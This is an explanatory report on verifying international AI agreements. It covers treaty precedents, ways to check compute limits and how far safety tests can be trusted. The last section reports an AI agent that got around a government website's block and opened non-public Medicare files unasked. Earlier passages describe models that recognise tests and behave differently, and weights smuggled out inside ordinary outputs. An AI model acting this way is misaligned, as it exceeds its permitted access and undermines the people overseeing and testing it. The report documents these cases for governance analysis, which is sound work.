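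In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending virus samples abroad. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory. Critics accused it of endangering everyone, but it had not clearly broken a promise, because the International Health Regulations required states to report outbreaks and did not plainly require them to hand over viruses.

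WHO members had few ways to punish Indonesia without also harming themselves, so they renegotiated and in 2011 adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share samples of viruses that might cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that want the samples must sign contracts with WHO promising something in return, such as a share of the vaccine they make in a pandemic. Companies also pay half the network's running costs. The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts bind the companies. Influenza has not caused a pandemic since then, so nobody knows whether companies and their governments would deliver when vaccines were scarce.

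Negotiators are now trying to extend this bargain to other diseases. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most contentious part, an annex on access to pathogens and the benefits from them. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), wealthier countries want scientists everywhere to have quick, easy access to pathogen data. They point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus and vaccine developers could start work almost at once. Poorer countries remember that they received those vaccines last. Some of them want a database open only to users who sign contracts with WHO.

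The September round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex ended without consensus on which pathogens the annex should cover, what countries must do when they find one, or which laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Ramakrishnan was reporting for a campaign group that supports developing countries, and delegates told the group that positions were nonetheless converging. Two more weeks of talks in November failed to complete the text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Members cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*.

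A similar dispute could arise over AI incident reports. A country that reports a dangerous flaw in a model helps the developer fix it, but the developer may be a foreign company whose best models that country cannot buy. The influenza case suggests that such countries will eventually ask for something in return, and that the terms would be easier to settle before an emergency than during one.

### Data sharing between distrustful partners

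The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, shows what can happen when a hostile government is already a member. Members agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export they will control, and tell one another about sales and refused licences. The arrangement has no inspections, and every decision requires consensus. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it has blocked updates to the lists, and other members have had to coordinate new controls separately. Some observers suspect that Russia stays mainly to gather intelligence. Wasil and colleagues point out that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling it.

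Allies can have trouble sharing data too. European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it will be adequately protected there. In 2000 the European Commission accepted an arrangement called Safe Harbor, under which American companies certified that they followed certain privacy rules. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data, and in 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor.

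The two sides negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the court struck down in 2020. It found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court. A third arrangement has been in force since 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

Data kept flowing after both judgments because companies could switch to individual contracts with privacy clauses, though these were legally risky. In 2023 Irish regulators fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers that relied on such contracts.

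The arrangements failed because a private citizen could ask a court to compare them with European law, and the court would not defer to the diplomats, even though neither government had repudiated its promise. If states agreed to share AI incident reports that included users' conversations, European courts could apply the same test. The states could reduce that risk by sharing test scores and descriptions of flaws without personal data.

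### Comparing the cases

| Case | How states checked compliance | Breach or near-breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards: Iraq | Inspections of declared sites | Secret enrichment before 1991 | Discovery after a war, then the Additional Protocol |
| Nuclear safeguards: North Korea | Inspections and satellite images | Undeclared plutonium | Eight-year freeze, then withdrawal and a bomb |
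| Iran deal of 2015 | Close monitoring | US withdrawal while Iran complied | Iran gradually abandoned the limits |
| INF Treaty | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Russian cruise missile | Treaty ended in 2019 |
| New START | Inspections, data exchange, satellites | Russia stopped inspections and data | US did the same; treaty expired in 2026 |
| Chemical weapons: Syria | Inspections and investigations | Repeated chemical attacks | Loss of some rights; Russian vetoes |
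| Biological weapons | No inspectorate | Soviet weapons programme | Exposure by defectors; still no inspectorate |
| Aviation: Thailand | ICAO and FAA audits | Poor licensing of airlines | Restrictions on new flights, then reform |
| Montreal Protocol: Russia | Reports from members | Missed deadline | Aid and export restrictions; production ended |
| Influenza samples | No formal system before 2011 | Indonesia stopped sharing | New framework with benefits for sharers |
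| EU–US data transfers | Companies' own certification; courts | US surveillance | Court struck down two arrangements |

AI researchers cite most of these cases because they are famous, and treaties often become famous when something goes dramatically wrong, so the cases are not a random sample. The table also omits any breach that stayed secret and any that a government considered but abandoned because it feared inspectors. It therefore can't reliably show how often states cheat.

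People with no official role in verification exposed several of the breaches. Exiles revealed Iran's nuclear programme, defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and atmospheric scientists detected CFC emissions from China. Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong verification is essential. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system, as a warning. Inspections can also fail, though, as when Iraq deceived inspectors for years. An AI treaty would probably need both inspectors and protection for engineers who report what their employers or governments are doing.

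The penalties in the table are also hard to compare because the states had different amounts at stake. Thailand could fix its aviation regulator at modest cost, while North Korea's leaders may have believed that their survival depended on nuclear weapons. Restrictions on new flights would not have changed North Korea's behavior, and Thailand might have reformed under a much weaker threat.

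## Technical evidence: can a compute limit be checked?

In Iraq, nuclear inspectors checked the declared sites and missed the secret ones. Inspectors of a compute limit would likewise have to confirm what known AI chips are doing and look for undeclared ones.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A forbidden run of that length would need about 32,000 chips, costing roughly $1 billion at 2025 prices. Half as many chips could do the same work in 180 days, so inspectors would have to count chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run), which come to about 69 million for either run.

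Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside AI chips, which could record what the chips do.
2. Network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange.
3. Sensors that measure physical signals such as power use.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence.

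Baker and colleagues argue that any one of these layers could verify compliance if states fully developed it, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. They also expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advances much further. Their working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, draws on published work and 18 expert interviews and has not had formal peer review.

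### Accounting for the chips

AI chips are easiest to track at the factory, because few companies can make them. As *How to Catch a GPU* explains, ASML in the Netherlands builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms supply the high-speed memory. An inspectorate could record each chip as it left the production line and follow it to a registered data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that states could set up a register of chips and their owners in less than a year.

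Existing chips are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept such a register. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that further work could trace many of the others but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about thirty of the training runs in the example. States would have to declare their chips when they joined a treaty, and a state that planned to cheat could leave some out.

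Inspectors can check a random sample of the declared chips instead of counting them all. If an operator has secretly removed 1% of the chips in a data centre, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing. Cameras and guarded exits can discourage the operator from moving chips between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. It advises inspectors to check that the equipment works, because alleged chip smugglers have shown officials dummy servers with serial-number stickers.

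Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald think export authorities could introduce this check in about a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years, because they assume a state will attack its own chips to obtain the secret keys that identify them. A method that works against smugglers may therefore be too weak for a treaty between great powers.

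### Finding the data centres

A treaty could require operators to register every large data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest a threshold of one megawatt of power, or very roughly 1,000 H100s. Inspectors could then compare the power a site uses with what its declared chips should need. Unexplained power use might mean hidden chips, although a mixture of old and new equipment makes the comparison less precise.

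Cooling equipment visible in satellite images can help identify undeclared sites. The 32,000 chips in the example would draw 30 to 40 megawatts, and the site would have to remove the resulting heat. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

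One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records also help, because data centres use power steadily day and night, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and some of them are far larger than the site in the example.

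These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state conceals its data centres, inspectors cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 32,000 needed for the forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding hidden data centres. If tracking works, a hidden cluster can contain only chips that existed before the treaty, and these will gradually wear out and fall behind newer ones.

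The best evidence of a secret site may come from people who know about it. Building and running one takes engineers, electricians and suppliers, and states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews without new technology. Baker and colleagues warn that results depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider such evidence too unreliable to support an agreement by itself.

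A hidden site with unmodified chips could escape all three technical layers, because inspectors would have no devices there. Detection would then depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had an independent 30% chance of exposing the site, together they would have a 66% chance, about twice what was needed for deterrence in Gan's main example. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a government that employed a small, loyal team would reduce all three at once.

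### What the declared chips are doing

Inspectors can use a method called compute accounting at a declared data centre. They verify enough chip-hours to show that too few remain for a forbidden run, so they do not need to prove that no chip ever did forbidden work. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Inspectors must verify at least 68% of them to leave fewer than the 69 million needed for the run.

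Inspectors would have to verify a larger share of chip time if several data centres could work together. Ten such sites have 2.16 billion chip-hours, and inspectors would have to verify about 97% of those hours to be sure that the unverified time across all ten did not add up to a forbidden run.

Scher and Thiergart think limiting communication between chips is one of the most promising ways to do this soon. An operator would divide its chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. The pods could still run finished models (inference), because text takes up little bandwidth. But they could not efficiently exchange the large updates that chips share when they train a model together. A single pod would take about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. However, the limits might block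 permitted work with images or video, and they would be less effective if new training methods needed less communication.

Inspectors can get more detailed evidence by having part of the work re-run. The operator records what its chips did and gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short code that does not reveal the records but would no longer match them if anyone changed them. Inspectors later choose parts of the work at random, and another data centre repeats them. If the results match, the chips probably did what the operator declared.

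Neither side would give its rival the code and data behind its best models. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, and that reveals only whether the work followed the rules. They list a plan for building one as future work.

Re-running also has to allow for small differences, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers each time it runs. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed ways to estimate how much variation is normal, so that larger differences stand out. They tested their method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They wanted to catch thieves who steal a model by hiding its parameters in its ordinary answers, but treaty inspectors would also have to distinguish harmless variation from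 cheating.

### Prototypes and tests

Several groups are testing parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a network tap on the cables that enter and leave a data centre. The tap would compute cryptographic commitments for all the traffic, and inspectors could later demand the matching records. If 0.1% of those records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

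Each side could monitor the device through splitters that copy the light in an optical fibre, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other. The designers have only simulated it. Their software handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries around 2,500 times as much. They point to existing network equipment that runs at full speed and expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

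The tap is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of secret training out of the building unnoticed. It would not directly detect the training itself, and it would fail if the results had another way out. Cankaya and colleagues also calculate that, in the worst case, an operator could get a large model out within days by hiding it in a very large cluster's ordinary outputs.

Sensors can provide evidence without access to code or data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second electrical traces while chips ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their method distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models.

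If the errors were random, inspectors could overcome a 3% error rate by taking more readings from the same chip. But a state that disguised its training could cause the same error every time. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also recorded 680 traces in which they tried to make training look like inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) puts even more emphasis on disguise, with 59 of its 93 training workloads designed to look like something else. Its method uses readings that chips already report, so it does not slow them down. But an operator could falsify those readings, whereas an external probe does not depend on the operator's cooperation.

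*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) examines what inspectors could learn if they trusted neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. Changes in timing and memory delays revealed patterns of real activity, which is useful supporting evidence but falls far short of proving what a chip was computing.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a harder case, in which inspectors have only one power meter for the whole data centre. A large training run repeats the same steps, so its power use has a regular rhythm. Smaller runs in the same building have their own rhythms, which can make the large run's rhythm harder to detect.

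Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power readings alone would catch a state that was cheating, because it could slow its training to disguise it better. They suggested that inspectors briefly review the code for a permitted task, record its power use, and later check that the chip's readings still match the record. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also checks what the operator has declared, using the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. These tests show that training leaves a physical trace, but not yet that inspectors could reliably find it in a data centre whose operator had spent years preparing to deceive them.

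### Security features on chips

Some Nvidia chips, including the H100, support confidential computing, which keeps data secret during a calculation while letting outsiders confirm which program is running. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary of work by Harack and colleagues, the technology can already verify less sensitive computations on a limited scale. Nobody has shown publicly that it would withstand a state with physical control of the chips.

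The security processors that Aarne and Petrie describe would offer stronger protection. Each would sit beside an AI chip in a sealed enclosure, and tampering with the enclosure would disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the full design would take two to five years, although a simpler version might be ready in under two. Inspectors could fit it to existing chips, but they would first have to find those chips.

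States would also have to trust the factory that made the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If a state had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The examiners would still have to recognise the flaw. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. This is one reason they expect simpler devices outside the chip to be ready sooner.

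### How ready the methods are

Most time estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart. These estimates are expert judgements, and nobody has built a complete system that could test them.

| Method | State of development | What is still needed | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Usable now | Access and complete declarations | Under 1 year |
| Location from reply times | Proposal using existing technology | Keys that a state cannot extract | About 1 year for exports, 2–4 for a treaty |
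| Satellite images and power records | In use | Better detection of small sites | Under 1 year |
| Pods with slow outside connections | Proposal using existing equipment | Modified networks, cameras and visits | No firm estimate |
| Partial re-running | Proposal, with tests of some parts | A neutral data centre | A few years |
| Network taps | Simulated | Working hardware and attempts to defeat it | A few months for a demonstration |
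| Power sensors | Laboratory tests | Mass production and resistance to disguise | 1–3 years |
| Secure processors beside chips | Proposal | A trusted design and a sealed enclosure | 2–5 years |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | Legal protection and access to staff | Under 1 year |

Progress since those estimates has been limited. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classified on-chip counting of operations, proof of training and hardware off-switches as research projects. It found that power monitoring, physical inspection and controls on cloud access were ready to use. States can therefore already observe much about chips from the outside, but they cannot yet rely on what the chips report.

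Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about whole agreements. They find that states could not verify rules on computations in data centres today but probably could after five years of serious effort. States could already verify a project that pooled their resources, but detailed rules for AI weapons would still be difficult to verify after those five years. The forecast for data centres is more persuasive because it allows for rapid improvements in algorithms and for training spread across many sites, but it depends on governments choosing to pay for the work.

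Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term, although they agree that most methods need years of research. They think states could verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, because intrusive access can substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could live at a data centre, watch every chip and, in an emergency, disconnect the power. This is technically convincing, but it requires the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman found states most reluctant to give.

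### When the same ability needs fewer chips

Better algorithms can make a fixed compute limit outdated, and no verification method can prevent this. If the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a limit set at the amount needed today would be three times the amount needed a year from now. The actual rate is uncertain and may differ between abilities.

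| Years after signing | Compute needed | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate power | Cost of chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | $1 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 11 MW | $330 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 3.6 MW | $110 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | $37 million |

If the limit stays at 10^26 FLOP, after one year a developer can lawfully train a model that would originally have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after two years one that would have needed 9 × 10^26. Every state could then comply with the treaty and the models it was meant to prevent could still be trained.

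States could lower the limit each year, but then more companies could afford a forbidden run, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites. By the second year in the example, a forbidden run would need less than half the power at which satellites reliably find a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

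More efficient chips add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a chip can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. With chips a year newer, the run in the table would need only about 7 megawatts instead of 11. Tracking every new chip would help, because a state with a hidden stock would be limited to older chips.

A falling limit affects some methods more than others. Inspectors can keep watching a registered chip whatever the limit is, although covering more sites costs more. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore predicts that the search for hidden chips will fail first. This is a good reason to register chips early, while a cheat would still have to hide many of them.

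States could also restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might review training runs for forbidden methods. A violator might experiment on a small secret cluster but still want a large monitored one for the final training run, which would give inspectors another chance to catch it. But inspectors would have to examine the research itself, which would expose far more secrets than counting chips would.

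### Reinforcement learning, inference and dispersed training

A limit on training also has to define what counts as training. Developers first train a model on large amounts of data, then improve it in a stage called post-training. This stage often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to favour the attempts that scored well. The model produces those attempts through inference, the same process used to serve customers, so sensor readings from much of this work may resemble those from ordinary customer use.

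Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the initial training, another 5 × 10^25 to generate attempts, and 1 × 10^25 to adjust the model. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the limit in the example. If the treaty does not count the attempts, the total is 6 × 10^25 and the developer has complied. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. That addresses the gap in the rules, but inspectors would still have to distinguish generating attempts for training from permitted inference.

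Inference can also make a finished model more capable. A developer can let the model work on a problem for longer, or run thousands of copies at once, without further training. The developer can also use one model's outputs to train another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using automatic classifiers to check the content of all inference, including what users ask and which tools the model uses. Many governments and companies would find this monitoring much harder to accept than a power meter.

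Dispersed training spreads one run across several data centres. Seven sites with about 4,600 chips each could provide the 32,000 in the example, and each might draw as little as 5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor sites with 5,000 chips or fewer. Developers usually prefer large data centres because communication over long distances slows training, but a state trying to break a treaty might accept the delay.

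### Does AI suit count-and-cap rules?

Critics doubt that better inspection can solve these problems. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. One model can draft a legal document in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and an inspector would find the same chips in the same building. They argue that computing time, trained models and engineering talent do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings. They also expect China to cheat while American courts force American companies to comply. (By their own account, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing the count-and-cap argument.)

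This objection is strong against any treaty that tries to control how people use AI, and the shrinking chip counts above also support it. It is weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, because those runs depend on chips that only a few factories can make, and the experiments with sensors suggest that computing time is at least partly observable.

Dodge and Hochberg's own alternative also depends on tracking hardware. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, which it can enforce only if it knows where the chips are and who is using them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods developed for export controls could later help monitor an international agreement. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether China would allow checks than about whether states can count chips.

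Timing may be the more serious problem for the optimists. They expect the most trustworthy hardware to take up to five years, but in the example the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run falls from 32,000 to 1,200 in three. If governments wait for perfect verification, the limit may no longer be worth having. A chip register and inspections at the largest data centres could begin within a year, and would make the later search for hidden chips much smaller.

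## Technical evidence: can safety tests and shared information be trusted?

Safety test results are harder to verify than chip counts, which an inspector can check by counting again. Two honest testers can ask the same model the same questions and get different scores.

Suppose country A tests a new model, finds that it gives no useful help with biological weapons, and asks country B to accept the result. B must believe that A tested the model people will use. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or change its safeguards after release, and either step can alter its behaviour.

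B must also believe that the test measures the danger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a question meant to catch models helping with copyright violations. The question concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so by Canadian standards it did not test for copyright violations.

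Finally, B must believe that A has reported everything it found. If A ran twenty tests and published only the eighteen that went well, the published scores would be true but would still mislead B. More than 100 researchers and practitioners addressed this problem in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside testers who work inside AI companies. They want testers to control what they publish, disclose how much access they had, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. B would need similar assurances about A's government institute, which might want to protect a successful national company.

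### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have tested models together to find out how well their methods agree. They belong to a network founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. The network has published three joint testing exercises, the latest in July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for a later one in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found none.

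| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, UK and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks) and UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four, all anonymous |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge in several languages | Requests for help with crime, privacy breaches and copyright violations, and attempts to trick the model | Multi-step tasks involving fraud, data leaks and hacking |
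| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |

Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part in both later exercises. The United States did not take part in the third.

In the first exercise, the American institute scored the model at 96.4% on school mathematics and Singapore's scored it at 89.9% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and in the length limit they set on them. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

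The reading test produced a larger gap, although this time no team had made a mistake. The American team scored the model at 82.7%, Singapore at 77.5% and the UK at 73.3%. The Americans had spent more time refining their instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering. If a treaty had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80%, this model would have needed them in the United States but not in Singapore or the UK.

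For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. Because human grading is slow, the institutes also had a third model grade the responses. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. The most common difference was that the model accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

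The third exercise tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports about 1,500 tasks on fraud and data leaks. The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. If reviewers passed 40% of an agent's attempts, and a judge passed those plus another 23% of the total, the judge would report a pass rate of 63%. Adan and colleagues note that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

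The institutes designed these exercises to improve their methods, so the scores are little help in judging how dangerous the models are. The exercises are also weak evidence about testing between rivals, because the institutes settled their disagreement over mathematics by sharing code, which a rival might refuse to do.

Even within the network, some members rely on others to run the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, though the records do not show whether either country wanted to. An institute that relies on another to run the models can check the answers it receives but cannot easily check how the other institute produced them.

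### Why a low score proves little

Arms inspectors can often rely on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that identified banned missiles under the INF Treaty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that experts could check these readings against an objective standard, but that no equivalent yet exists for detecting whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to infer a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods are not mature enough to settle a dispute.

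A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is fairly convincing, because a model that completes a task has shown that it can. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or faulty equipment. For example, a model with a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The faults did not make those tasks impossible, but they may have lowered the scores.

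A state could therefore keep a promise to test its models and still learn very little, by putting little effort into the tests. It would have a motive to do so if a high score delayed a profitable release. This is much harder to do with a chip count, because an inspector can see whether someone has skipped a room.

Agreed rules on testing effort would help. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, completed in July 2026. The guidance covers how to choose tests, keep settings comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and record the results. A treaty could turn such advice into minimum requirements, for example by fixing the number of attempts and requiring testers to keep complete logs. These requirements would need frequent revision because criminals or foreign armies could use newer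 techniques than the official testers.

### When the model recognises the test

Bengio and colleagues found that models now detect tests more often. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and repeating the test does not correct the resulting error if the model detects the test every time.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but safety limits how far they can go. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain that the fraud and data-leak tests used only imitation tools, so an agent that tried to send stolen money could not actually send it. This made the tests safer but less realistic. The participants recommended more realistic tasks, partly to make it harder for models to notice the simulation. They also recommended recording the reasoning an agent writes down as it works, which can reveal unsafe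 plans even when the outcome is harmless.

A model's behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, even if it does not recognise the test, according to Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, adds that results vary more for complete systems than for single models, and more still for groups of agents. AI companies are also moving from single models towards systems and groups of agents, so testing is hardest for the products that most need it.

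A clean test result is therefore only one piece of evidence. States could reasonably rely on it alone for an ordinary product whose faults they could correct later. For a model that might escape human control, they would also need limits on what it could access and a way to monitor it after release.

### Testing without handing over the model or the questions

A developer will not want to give a foreign institute its model's weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. The institute may not want to show the developer its test questions, because the developer could train its model to pass, and detailed questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which testers publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material. This protects them but makes it harder for outsiders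 to judge how good the questions were.

Several methods could keep at least some of these secrets.

| Method | What it protects | Whom the parties must still trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending questions to a model on the developer's servers | The weights | The developer, which could record the questions or substitute another model | In use |
| Testing at a separate centre | The weights and the questions | Whoever runs the centre | Early use within one country |
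| Testing inside secure hardware | The weights and the questions, even from whoever owns the computers | The makers of the chips and software | Early demonstrations |
| Mathematical proof that a reported result is accurate | Depends on the design | Whoever chose the questions and settings | Research |

The easiest way to test a model is to send questions to the developer's servers, but this shows only the model's answers. Adan and colleagues cite research that found many rigorous safety checks need access to the model's internal workings.

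The United States has begun to use a separate centre. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, announced in July 2026 that it would test models on hidden questions in an isolated environment. Companies can submit models, and outside experts can submit questions. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to send its best model to an American agency, so an international version would need a host that both sides trusted, like the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

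Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust whoever hosts a test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites early demonstrations of test environments that keep the test questions private. However, such hardware remains unproven against a state that physically controls it.

A developer could link a test to the model on sale by giving testers a cryptographic commitment to the weights, like those proposed for records of computing work. Testers could then detect any later change to the weights. But developers change their models often, so the parties would have to agree which changes require a new test. The commitment would also not cover the tools and instructions the developer had added around the model, which can affect its behaviour as much as a change in the weights.

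### Silence is harder to detect than a lie

Other states can check a false report, but they have no claim to check when a government reports nothing. If a government claims that a model scored 20% on a hacking test, for example, a partner can repeat the test or compare the claim with other evidence.

If a country has a reportable incident in one year out of five, a government that reports every incident will still report nothing in 80% of years, while one that hides every incident will never report anything. One year without a report therefore barely helps to tell them apart. Ten such years in a row would be suspicious, because an honest government would have only an 11% chance of such a run, but ten years is a very long time in AI.

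An agreement could require each state to declare every three months whether it knows of any reportable incidents. A state that was hiding one would then have to lie rather than stay silent, and a whistleblower or a leaked document could later prove the lie. This would not help when a government did not know about an incident, which may be the more common problem with AI systems.

### The Medicare breach

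In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI visited an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicines. The website publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the site blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and opened files that were not public, although nobody had asked it to. It obtained only aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

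OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of its models' past behaviour, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI had an internal record of the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. It told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody saw the email for about 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

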